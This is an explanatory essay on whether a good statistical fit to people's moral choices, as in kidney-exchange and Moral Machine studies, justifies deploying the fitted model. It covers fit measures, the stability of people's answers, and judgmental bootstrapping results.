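# When a good fit to human moral choices justifies deploying the fitted model

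## What is a model of moral choices, and why would anyone let it decide?

A model of moral choices is a formula that predicts what people would choose in a moral case from a description of the case. Researchers fit the model by collecting people's answers to many such cases and adjusting the numbers in the formula until its outputs match the answers as closely as possible. Some fitted models predict fairly well, and several research groups have proposed deploying them, which means letting them affect real decisions, whether as advice, as a tie-breaker or as the decision itself.

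In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, for example, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 online participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a single available kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Those options make eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. Every participant judged all 28 pairs, taking seven minutes on average, for a total of 8,092 choices.

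This way of collecting judgements, in which people see two options and choose one, is called pairwise elicitation. Most people would struggle to say how many years of age would offset a drinking habit. Here they only have to pick a patient, and the statistician works out the trade-off their choices imply.

### From choices to a formula

Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats every choice as a contest between two players. Each option has a positive score, and the probability that people choose A over B is A's share of the two scores added together:

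$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Fitting means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the kidney survey, the young, light-drinking, healthy patient had a score of 1 by convention, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission had a fitted score of 0.236. The formula therefore predicts that a randomly picked participant would favour the healthy patient with probability 1/(1 + 0.236), or about 0.81.

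A separate score for every patient is workable when there are eight of them. Real patients differ in far too many ways, so modellers usually compute the score from the patient's features. Suppose the logarithm of each score is a weighted sum of features. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns into this:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = w_1(a_1-b_1) + w_2(a_2-b_2) + \dots$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A, which are zero when the two patients are equally likely to be chosen and negative when B is more likely. On the right side, $a_1$ and $b_1$ are the two patients' values on the first feature, and $w_1$ is the weight of that feature. The weights are the adjustable numbers in this model, which statisticians call logistic regression.

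In an invented example, the weights are 0.10 for each year of life the transplant would add, 0.5 for each dependent child, and −0.3 for each daily drink.

| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B | Weight × (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 0.10 | 10 | 20 | −1.0 |
| Dependent children | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Daily drinks | −0.3 | 3 | 0 | −0.9 |

The contributions add up to −0.9. Converting back gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.9), about 0.29, so the model predicts that 29 people in 100 would give the kidney to A. A's two children exactly cancel B's ten extra years, so the −0.9 comes entirely from the drinking. The weights also imply that one child is worth five life-years and that one daily drink offsets three, though nobody in such a survey stated these exchange rates.

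A score predicts how often people choose a patient, not how much it matters to save that patient. In the kidney survey, the top score was more than four times the second-highest, but Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. Nearly everyone might choose the first patient even if they each had only a very slight preference.

### How to tell whether the fit is good

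Freedman and colleagues also work through a small made-up case. Out of 100 people, 63 pick patient a over b, 72 pick a over c, and 58 pick b over c. The best-fitting scores for a, b and c (1, 0.57 and 0.40) reproduce these results as 64, 71 and 59. The in-sample fit, meaning how well a model reproduces the same choices that set its numbers, is excellent here, but it is also easy to achieve. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the model has two free numbers to match three results. With a third, it could match all three exactly, whatever the answers were, even if some were accidental clicks.

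The usual remedy is to set aside some of the data before fitting and test the fitted model on it. The model's held-out accuracy is the share of those choices it predicts correctly.

The best-known dataset for this purpose comes from the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues designed it to gauge public expectations and describe it in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). In each dilemma, a car's brakes have failed. It can stay on course or swerve, somebody dies either way, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. A session has 13 dilemmas. Across sessions the game varies nine factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, men or women, fit or less fit, high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, lawful crossers or jaywalkers, and whether the car must swerve. The game gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries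 and territories.

In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) took about 12.5 million of these decisions, all between two groups of pedestrians, and fitted several models to 80% of them. On the remaining 20%, a formula that counted every character equally predicted 57.1% of decisions correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Giving each type of character its own weight raised accuracy to 73.2%, and adding penalties for having to swerve and for crossing illegally raised it to 76.3%. A far more flexible model, a neural network, reached only 77.4%, which suggests that the simple formula captured most of what was predictable from these features.

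A model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about particular dilemmas. In one, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally, a cat is crossing legally, and the car must swerve to spare the woman. About 78% of people saved her. The 76.3% model predicted 41%, because it applied penalties for both the illegal crossing and the swerve and had no term for the fact that the alternative was a cat. Agrawal and colleagues found the error by looking for dilemmas where the neural network did much better, and they fixed it by adding variables for the type of dilemma.

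Held-out accuracy is a better test than in-sample fit, but still a weak one. The held-out choices come from the same website, the same sort of visitor, the same cast of characters and the same forced choice between two deaths. Any quirk of the survey therefore appears in both portions of the data, and reproducing it raises the model's score. This matters if the question format itself produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally, as Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. The kidney survey would give an even weaker test. It contains only 28 distinct questions, so a held-out answer would nearly always be another person's reply to a question already in the fitting data. Nobody was asked about a 50-year-old, so no such test could show how the model ought to treat one.

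### Where people have built such models

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) turned Moral Machine data into a working decision procedure. They used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people to fit a separate model to each person's answers, with a formula closely related to the logistic formula. They then averaged everyone's weights into a summary model. When a car faces a dilemma that no technical fix or legal rule resolves, the software picks the option that scores highest under this summary model.

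The paper reports 98.2% accuracy on dilemmas with two options. This is how often the summary model picks the same winner as a vote among the individual models, so it tests the averaging without comparing the result to human answers. It does not measure how well each individual model represents the person it was fitted to, and Noothigattu and colleagues concede that about 14 comparisons per person may be too few. In their simulations with artificial voters, models fitted to 30 comparisons each recovered the correct group decision 84.3% of the time, and models fitted to 100 did so 92.4% of the time.

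Freedman and colleagues proposed a narrower use. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are medically incompatible with them, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the fitted scores are used only to choose among them, so they can never reduce the number of transplants in a given round. In simulations covering five years, the exchange matched about 62% of patients with or without the scores. But with them, it matched the top-ranked type of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked type, and most of the difference affected people whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order changed almost nothing, so only the ranking mattered for this purpose.

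Neither team took its system beyond a demonstration. Freedman and colleagues say they do not advocate using their weights in a real exchange, which would need input from patients, donors and surgeons. Awad and colleagues write that policymakers need not follow the public preferences the study measured.

A food charity came closer to using such a model. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, which passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff answered pairwise questions about who should get a delivery. The researchers built a model of each participant, used it to rank the possible recipients, and treated each ranking as a weighted vote. On 1,760 past donations, the method spread food more evenly than the staff had, over slightly shorter distances. But Lee and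 colleagues tested it only on those records, designed it to give suggestions to a human dispatcher, and named field deployment as the next step. Procaccia, a co-author, still presents results on historical data in a lecture, *Social Choice and AI* (2026). Dispatchers now use a ranking tool that grew out of a partnership with Lee. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, it screens recipients by opening hours and accepted food, then moves up those that are close by or have waited longest. The description includes no fitted models of stakeholders.

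The closest thing to a real deployment is probably the American system for allocating donor lungs. The old system, which gave great weight to geography, ended in March 2023, according to Consult QD's *Revising the US Lung Allocation System to Improve Patient Access to Transplant*. Its replacement ranks candidates by a composite score. While designing that score, analysts fitted a model to thousands of past match runs to uncover the priorities implicit in the existing policy, and UNOS, the United Network for Organ Sharing, credits the results with informing the new framework. Committee members and the wider transplant community also weighed attributes such as medical urgency and post-transplant survival against one another. A meeting summary from the national transplant network, OPTN (2020), says the results of that exercise "can help inform" the weights. Valapour traces the 15% weight on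 "candidate biology" and the 20% on "patient access" to the match-run analyses, and adds that the committee then required further analysis. Fitted preferences have therefore helped to shape a rule that ranks real patients, but only after a committee considered them. The match runs also recorded what an earlier policy had done, rather than anyone's moral judgement about two patients.

### The argument from fit to deployment

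There are respectable reasons for wanting such a model. When a car is about to crash, there is no time to consult anyone. Some decisions, such as which advertisement to show, are too small to bother a person with one by one, though together they may matter a great deal. In a kidney exchange, the moral question is tied to a computation no human could do by hand, and committees already set the priorities in a way Freedman and colleagues describe as ad hoc. Freedman's earlier thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (2017), objects that hand-written moral rules have loopholes and conflict in real cases, and expresses the hope that people will more readily support a policy they helped to shape. Because philosophers have not agreed on the correct principles, Noothigattu and colleagues propose aggregating people's opinions instead.

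From there the argument is short. The model predicts people's moral choices well, so its outputs are a good guide to what should happen, so it may guide what does happen. Held-out accuracy supports the opening claim. The conclusion needs at least five more, which usually go unstated:

1. The data pin down a stable rule. If people answer the same question differently next week, or if quite different weights would fit the answers equally well, the fitted weights may describe one afternoon's clicking.

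2. The choices measure moral judgement. One participant in the food study, the director of a shelter and food pantry, had doubts about this in his own case. The model fitted to his pairwise answers predicted them with 90% accuracy, and a set of rules he wrote himself managed 76%. He chose his own rules, because he did not trust his answers.

3. The rule holds in the cases the model will meet in use. Real kidney patients are not all 30 or 70, and a survey with two ages leaves the treatment of everyone in between to the modeller's assumptions.

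4. Matching people is the right standard. Moral Machine visitors strongly favoured sparing the young. A German ethics commission had ruled in 2017 that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by age. A perfect model of the visitors would break that rule, and it would do so because it was accurate.

5. The evidence is strong enough for the stakes. A model that is right three times in four may be plenty for suggesting which food pantry to ring first, when a dispatcher can ignore the suggestion and another delivery comes tomorrow. A patient who loses a lung to a wrong prediction may not get a second offer.

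## How much does a good fit show about the people it was fitted to?

In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), the psychologists Roberts and Pashler objected to believing a theory just because someone had set its adjustable numbers to match the data. They argued that before being persuaded by a good fit, a reader needs to know which patterns the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those patterns out, and whether they were ever likely. They knew of no theory that had been supported mainly by good fits and had led to demonstrable progress.

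Freedman and colleagues' made-up survey of 100 people is small enough to check by hand. In it, 63 people preferred patient a to b, and 58 preferred b to c. The Bradley-Terry formula multiplies odds along such a chain, so those two results settle the odds it has to predict for a against c:

$$\frac{63}{37}\times\frac{58}{42}\approx 2.35$$

Odds of 2.35 to 1 are a probability of about 70%, and the survey found 72%. The formula can't fit every possible survey. For example, no choice of scores could reproduce one in which majorities preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a. But 100 people is a small sample. If the three results came from separate samples of that size, any figure from about 54% to 83% for a against c would be statistically compatible with the formula. A crowd that prefers a to b and b to c will usually prefer a to c, so few people would have bet on a figure outside that range even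 without the formula, and the fit was close to guaranteed. The real kidney survey is a tougher test because seven free scores for its eight patients must reproduce 28 results, which leaves 21 ways for the formula to fail.

Two years later Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe replied in *Theory development should begin (but not end) with good empirical fits*. A theory that cannot reproduce the data even with its numbers freely adjusted has a serious problem, so fit is a sensible first test. Roberts and Pashler answered that passing a test means something only if the theory might plausibly have failed it. Neither side thought a good fit was enough, and they disagreed mostly about emphasis. But Rodgers and Rowe were defending the use of fits early in research, when a wrong theory does little harm, and using the model to allocate kidneys comes well after that stage.

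Pitt and Myung, in *When a good fit can be bad* (2002), proposed judging models by how well they generalise to new data. Held-out accuracy measures this in a limited way, but it does not show how many other patterns of choice the model could have matched equally well.

### Measuring what a fit is worth

A raw accuracy figure means little until one knows what was achievable. Predicting stock movements from past prices with 55% accuracy would be a triumph, and predicting the movement of the Earth with 55% accuracy would be hopeless. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use this contrast to motivate a measure they call completeness, which is the share of the possible improvement that a model achieves:

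$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{naive error} - \text{model error}}{\text{naive error} - \text{best achievable error}}$$

The naive error comes from a crude rule such as tossing a coin. The best achievable error comes from a table that lists every distinct case in the data and predicts whatever people typically answered in that case. Given enough answers per case, no formula that uses the same features can predict better than this table.

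The Moral Machine data are large enough for this comparison. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), a longer study than the one described earlier, used 15.2 million decisions between groups of pedestrians. Its best simple formula predicted 76.8% of decisions correctly, and the table predicted 80.4%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the formula is (76.8 − 50)/(80.4 − 50), or about 88%, complete. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the table was tested on the same decisions used to build it, which inflated its score. No formula of this kind can predict the remaining 19.6% of decisions, because visitors disagree with one another and the description of a dilemma contains no information about who is answering.

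A model can be nearly complete and still be open to Roberts and Pashler's objection. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) therefore also fit models to many randomly generated patterns of answers that obey only some minimal rule, such as that people prefer more money to less. For each pattern, they divide the model's remaining error by the naive rule's error. The average of these ratios is the model's restrictiveness, which is 0 if the model can fit every pattern exactly and 1 if it does no better than the naive rule.

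Their main example is cumulative prospect theory, a formula for how people value gambles, which the earlier paper had found to be 95% complete on real answers. The formula also fitted the invented answers quite well, even though it looks strict because it has just three adjustable numbers. Its success with real people is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. A model of how people play unfamiliar games fitted most of the invented data badly and the real data much better, which is good evidence that it captures something about the players.

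*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) explains that each extra adjustable number raises completeness but lowers restrictiveness, so a modeller should ask how much completeness it adds for the restrictiveness lost. This is harder to answer when nobody can write the formula down. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026), Fudenberg, Gao and You tested a language model that predicted people's valuations of gambles directly and an AI agent that predicted them by writing and running code. The two were almost equally complete, but the agent could match far more of the invented patterns.

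Both measures have limits. Completeness scores only the best-fitting version of a formula, as *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) points out, so a theory gets no credit for implying beforehand which weights were likely. Restrictiveness depends on which invented patterns the analyst considers worth trying. An earlier proposal was to measure the share of all possible data patterns that a model can predict, but Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017) rejected it in *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*. A flexible model can still predict well, but its flexibility weakens the inference from "this formula fits" to "this is how people weigh things". A designer needs that inference to say that a kidney algorithm follows the public's values.

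### The noise ceiling

The table of typical answers gives a ceiling for a model of the crowd. For a model of one person, the ceiling depends on how often that person repeats an answer. Suppose someone judges the same cases on two occasions and agrees with herself 82% of the time. Suppose also that she has a settled view on every case, and that each answer has the same chance $s$ of slipping to the other option, independently of the rest. Two answers match if both are sound or both are slips:

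$$(1-s)^2 + s^2 = 0.82$$

The solution is $s = 0.1$. Even a model that matched her settled view on every case would miss the one answer in ten where she slips, so no model can exceed 90% on average. A score of 88% on her answers is therefore close to the maximum, and a score of 95% on a small test is partly luck.

The ceiling may be lower than that. If she is certain about 64% of the cases and answers the other 36% at random, as if tossing a fair coin, her two answers still agree 82% of the time (64% plus half of 36%), but the best possible model gets only 82% right. The agreement rate alone therefore puts the ceiling between 82% and 90%, and narrowing that range takes more than two answers per case. Even this range can be wrong if the slips are not independent, because a person who misreads the same line both times will look perfectly reliable.

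A model with a low ceiling can still give good advice, since a formula that leaves out a person's slips may even advise better than the person would. But nobody can interpret an accuracy figure without knowing how often participants would give the same answer to the same question again. The kidney survey showed each participant each pair only once, so it can't provide that number.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

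In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked the same people the same kidney questions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to ten sessions of 60 pairs of patients each. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the smaller study and twice in the larger. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. Many participants dropped out, and the results come from the 19 people in the smaller study and 52 in the larger who gave at least 300 answers.

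Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that match that person's own majority choice. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. The 82% in the example above was instead the chance that two answers agree. Two of this person's ten answers, drawn at random, would agree only 64% of the time. Because the majority choice is determined from the answers themselves, stability cannot fall below 50%, and a person who answered by tossing a coin ten times would be 62% stable on average.

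On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people made their usual choice about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, they did so on average 89.7% of the time in the smaller study, where only one pair really divided people, and between 85.8% and 87.9% of the time in the larger. So people departed from their usual choice in 10% to 14% of their answers on controversial pairs, although the paper's abstract gives the range as 10–18%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study answered every repeated pair the same way each time.

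Wrong clicks cannot explain much of this inconsistency. In the larger study, a window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste is not a good explanation either, because on the controversial pairs people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. People were least consistent when the weights fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores.

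On one controversial pair, the vote split 53 to 47, yet individuals gave the same answer 86% of the time when asked again. Most of the split therefore comes from consistent disagreement between people. A single model of the crowd could predict at most 53% of the answers to this pair, while a set of personal models could predict about 86%.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on only about 80% of pairs. As a control, the researchers answered the same questions using a fixed rule and fitted models to those answers in the same way. These models agreed on only 88% to 89% of pairs, so more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person could come from fitting a model to about 60 answers, without any change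 in the person. The control rule ranked the features strictly, though, and human rules may be easier or harder to recover.

Models of different people agreed on 73% to 75% of pairs, so on this measure people resembled themselves only about six percentage points more than they resembled strangers. The comparison is biased toward agreement between strangers, because the models used to measure it drew on all of each person's sessions and so suffered less from having little data.

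Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Each session again had 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session, and the patients now differed on up to eight features. Under the same majority-choice definition of stability, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They did so least often when nearly every feature favoured the same patient.

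Keswani and colleagues used a separate measure for the fitted models, called model stability, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. If models from two sessions agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, their stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Models from sessions further apart in time tended to agree less. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but most participants who finished the study did so in little more than a week.

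Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median on both kinds of stability. For 153 people, both their answers and their fitted models were in the less stable half. Personal models, each trained on part of one person's data, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 people in the more stable half on both measures. With a language model fine-tuned on everybody's answers, the gap was 5 points. These gaps are not visible in an average accuracy figure. In the least stable group, models fitted to one session also tended to get worse over later questions, and the decline was significant for three of the four sessions used for fitting.

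### A change of mind, or noise?

Suppose two people each pick patient A in eight of ten sessions. One picks A in the first eight sessions and B in the last two, while the other picks B only in the second and seventh. They are equally stable by the definition above, but the first person seems to have changed her mind and the second seems to have slipped twice. A model of the first person should perhaps use only her latest answers, while a model of the second should use all of them.

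The timing of inconsistent answers is the most direct evidence, from choices alone, of whether people made random errors or changed their minds. Random errors should make two answers from the same afternoon disagree about as often as two answers a week apart, while a change of mind should make answers a week apart disagree more often. The slow drift in the fitted models suggests that some people did change their minds, or at least that something other than random error was involved.

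Keswani and colleagues also argue that the instability cannot be just random noise, because people were less stable on pairs they found difficult and when they used many features. But a person whose weights never changed would also waver more on difficult pairs, since in the logistic formula a fixed amount of noise often reverses a close call and hardly ever reverses a clear one. She might also be indifferent between two similar patients, in which case choosing a different one on another day is consistent. Boerstler and colleagues accept this possibility but add that the patients will care which of them is chosen.

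Even a real change in how people choose may not belong in the model. Over the sessions, the people with the steadiest answers came to rely on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have worked out what mattered to them, or may have been tired and started ignoring some of the information. Someone building a kidney model would want to keep the later answers if people had worked out what mattered, and discard them if people were tired. The choices look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. A simple first step would be to show participants a pair on which they had reversed themselves and ask which answer they stand by.

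### The same accuracy from different rules

Even if everyone answers with perfect consistency, more than one rule may fit the data. Imagine a survey in which patients aged 30, 50 and 70 would gain 25, 15 and 5 years of life from a transplant. Every 20 years of age means 10 fewer life-years gained, so a modeller can explain the choices with either age or life-years. One formula gives each life-year gained a weight of 0.1, while another ignores life-years and gives each year of age a weight of −0.05.

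| Patient A against patient B | Life-years formula: chance of A | Age formula: chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, gains 25 years / aged 70, gains 5 years | 88% | 88% |
| Aged 50, gains 15 years / aged 70, gains 5 years | 73% | 73% |
| Aged 30, gains 5 years / aged 60, gains 10 years | 38% | 82% |

The formulas match on every pair the survey could contain, so their held-out accuracy would be identical and more data from that survey would not separate them. But one formula is based on medical benefit and the other favours the young, so they pick different people on the last row, where the young patient has a second serious illness. In real data the two features would be only roughly correlated, so a very large sample might eventually be enough to distinguish the formulas.

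Designers can avoid this problem by drawing each feature at random, as both kidney stability studies did for most of their pairs, but different rules can still fit almost equally well. Boerstler and colleagues refitted models to random portions of one person's answers and compared the most accurate model with some that were 4% to 6% less accurate. The models agreed on 90% to 98% of pairs. For the rest, the choice of patient depended on which portion of the answers the modeller used.

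Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, looked for the rules themselves. Earlier interviews had found that people deciding about kidneys use shortcuts, such as asking only whether a patient has any dependents at all. A standard logistic formula cannot represent this, because it gives the second child the same weight as the first. Cousins and colleagues replace the fixed weights with a small function for each feature:

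$$\log\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = \sum_i \big[h_i(a_i) - h_i(b_i)\big]$$

Each $h_i$ converts a feature's raw value into a contribution to the patient's score, and the fitting procedure determines its shape. If every $h_i$ is a straight line, the model reduces to the old formula. An $h_i$ can also jump at a threshold or stay flat for a feature the person ignores. In a further version, its shape can depend on another feature.

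On the data from Boerstler's smaller study, the new models and logistic regression both predicted 90% of held-out choices on average, and a neural network predicted 89%. These accuracies give almost no reason to choose between the models, but the models can contain quite different rules. In the new model of one participant, having any dependents mattered far more than how many, and years of life gained counted only for patients without dependents. That model was right 78% of the time. A logistic model of the same person was right 76% of the time and contained neither pattern. If two patients differed only in that one had one child and the other had two, the logistic model would clearly favour the parent of two, while the new model would treat them nearly alike.

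A difference of two percentage points is well within the variation between test runs, so it cannot show that this participant thinks in thresholds. The simulated decision-makers are better evidence because the researchers wrote their rules. One gave a point each for the larger gain in life-years, having dependents and waiting more than six years, with some random noise added. The new model recovered the thresholds and predicted 76% of choices, while logistic regression missed them and still predicted 74%. A team that used logistic regression and looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to suspect that its formula was wrong. For real people, the corresponding check is to show them the recovered rule and ask whether they recognise it. Cousins and colleagues say that such user studies are still needed.

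### Using a fit to find what is missing

A fit is more useful when the modeller looks for its failures. The longer study by Agrawal and colleagues turned this into a procedure. In a huge dataset, the largest differences between a model's predictions and the data are mostly noise, so listing them is a poor way to find the model's mistakes. The largest difference in their dataset was for a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of people had chosen to kill the humans, and the simple formula had predicted 11.5% for this one, so the odd result was probably a fault in the data.

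Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the formula with a neural network trained on the same decisions. The network had more than 3,000 adjustable numbers and could pick up any regularity, but it was trained on millions of decisions, so a single strange dilemma had little effect on it. Where the network and the formula disagreed, the formula was likely to be missing a real regularity in the decisions. The researchers sorted the largest disagreements into groups, thought of a principle that would explain each group, added it to the formula and repeated the process.

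The earliest additions to the formula included preferences for humans over animals and for the young over the old. Later ones combined features, such as a child crossing illegally. After four rounds, accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, matching the network's. The formula had improved more than this small gain suggests, because it now contained principles that made a large difference in particular dilemmas, and people could read every one of them.

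A pattern found by searching through data may still be an accident, so the team ran three new experiments and registered its predictions beforehand. In one, people chose between saving a human and saving a dog. They saved criminals 11 to 28 percentage points less often than other humans, and the difference was significant in all 18 comparisons. Another tested whether people excuse children for crossing illegally unless an adult is with them. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and seven of the eight comparisons predicted to show no difference showed none. The last concerned crossings without a signal, where people gave the benefit of the doubt to pedestrians they already favoured, and all eight predictions for that experiment held.

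These experiments meet Roberts and Pashler's demand much better than the 76.8% figure does, because the team said in advance what would count against its claims, and one prediction in each direction failed. The experiments also used new participants, but the dilemmas kept the Moral Machine's characters and forced choice, so the results confirm only how people answer that kind of question.

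## Can a model of a judge do better than the judge?

Inconsistency limits how well a model can predict someone's judgments, but it also provides the best argument for deploying such a model on its fit alone. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) makes this argument about clinical psychologists. A clinician "has his days", when boredom, tiredness or distraction leads him to rate the same patient differently, and these lapses can only make him less accurate. A formula fitted to his past ratings keeps the weights he usually gives to each piece of information and applies them the same way every time. The formula may therefore be more accurate than the clinician, even though it was fitted only to his ratings, without data on patient outcomes.

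A model that judges better than the people it was fitted to would appeal to designers of moral models, because they have no record of right answers to learn from. A formula would give the same answer each time to the repeated kidney questions, on which people sometimes reversed themselves.

### The lens model equation

Psychologists analyse such cases with the lens model, which grew out of the work of Egon Brunswik. A judge looks at several cues, such as test scores, and estimates a criterion, which is the independent fact that shows whether the judgement was right, such as a later diagnosis. The analyst fits one weighted sum of the cues to the judge's ratings and another to the criterion. Five correlations then describe the situation:

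- $r_a$ is the judge's validity, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the criterion.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula fitted to them. This is the in-sample fit of the model of the judge.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the criterion and the formula fitted to it, so it measures how predictable the criterion is from the cues.
- $G$ is the correlation between the outputs of the two formulas. It is high when the judge weights the cues in roughly the best way.
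- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas miss. It is positive when the judge notices something real that a weighted sum of the cues cannot express.

To connect them, rescale the ratings and the criterion so that each has a standard deviation of 1. Each rating is the formula's prediction plus a remainder. Across all the cases, the predictions have a standard deviation of $R_s$ and the remainders have one of $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$. The criterion splits in the same way, into parts of size $R_e$ and $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$. Least-squares fitting leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with both formulas. The predictions can then covary only with each other, and so can the remainders:

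$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The model of the judge has no remainder, so the second term disappears. Its outputs have a standard deviation of $R_s$ instead of 1, and converting their covariance with the criterion into a correlation means dividing by $R_s$. This gives the model's validity:

$$r_m = \frac{G R_e R_s}{R_s} = G R_e$$

The model's lead over the judge is the difference between the two:

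$$r_m - r_a = G R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The first term is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from the formula, and the second is the accuracy the model loses by omitting any good reasons the judge had for doing so. If the judge's departures are purely random, $C$ is zero and the model is more accurate than the judge whenever $G$ and $R_e$ are positive.

The expression for the model's validity does not include $R_s$, the model's fit to the judge. Given enough cases to estimate the weights, a model that fits its judge closely is no more likely to be accurate than one that fits loosely. A close fit even weakens the case for replacing the judge, because the model and the judge become interchangeable as $R_s$ approaches 1. Among Goldberg's clinicians, $R_s$ was unrelated to accuracy.

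### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, which had diagnosed each of them as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. The 29 clinicians saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, and rated how psychotic the profile looked. Goldberg modeled each clinician by fitting 11 weights to the clinician's ratings, and used the diagnoses only to score the clinicians and their models.

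On average, $G$ was .68, $R_e$ was .46, $R_s$ was .77 and $C$ was .08. The model's validity is therefore .68 × .46, or .31. For the judge, the first term is .68 × .46 × .77, or .24, and the second is .08 × .89 × .64, or .05. They add up to .29, which differs slightly from the clinicians' actual average of .28 because the calculation combines rounded averages. Inconsistency lowered the typical clinician's validity by about .07, but insight that the formula could not express raised it by about .05, so the model was only slightly more accurate than the clinician.

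| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores | .46 |
| Simple formula built on diagnoses | .44 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | .43 |
| Most accurate clinician | .39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | .35 |
| Model of that average | .33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | .31 |
| Typical clinician | .28 |
| Least accurate model of a clinician | .16 |
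| Least accurate clinician | .14 |

Of the 29 models, 25 beat the clinician they came from. Models fitted to one-seventh of the patients beat their clinicians on the remaining patients 79% of the time, and models fitted to one-tenth did so 72% of the time. But in one of the seven groups of patients, the typical clinician reached .20 and the typical model only .13.

The average of all the clinicians did better than its own model. Averaging had already cancelled much of the random error, raising $R_s$ from .77 to .89, so the model had little error left to remove but still omitted the useful insight. A model of a crowd, like the kidney scores fitted to 289 people, may be quicker than a vote, and it can rank patients the crowd never saw, but Goldberg's argument gives no reason to think it more accurate than the crowd. The drawback of pooling, as Goldberg points out, is that every clinician has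 to judge every case.

The simple formula built on diagnoses, which added three of the scores and subtracted two others, beat all the clinicians and all their models. Goldberg recommended modelling the judge only where nobody has outcomes to learn from. But without outcomes, nobody can tell which judge to model, and the accuracy of the models in this study ranged from .16 to .43.

### Does the judge's policy matter?

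Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, found the same effect in his department's admissions. According to Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a formula fitted to the committee's decisions on 384 applicants correlated .78 with those decisions. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reports that staff's later ratings of the students who enrolled correlated .19 with the committee's ratings and .25 with the model's predictions. Only 23 students had usable committee ratings, so the .19 is imprecise and statistically compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.24 to .56.

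Dawes at first gave much the same explanation as Goldberg, that a model distils the valid principles a judge follows erratically. "I was wrong," wrote Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. He had asked a research assistant to build formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction in which each cue counted, and to make 10,000 of them for each of several studies. Dawes's later paper compares their average validity with that of the judges and their models:

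| Task | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Student grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Student grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
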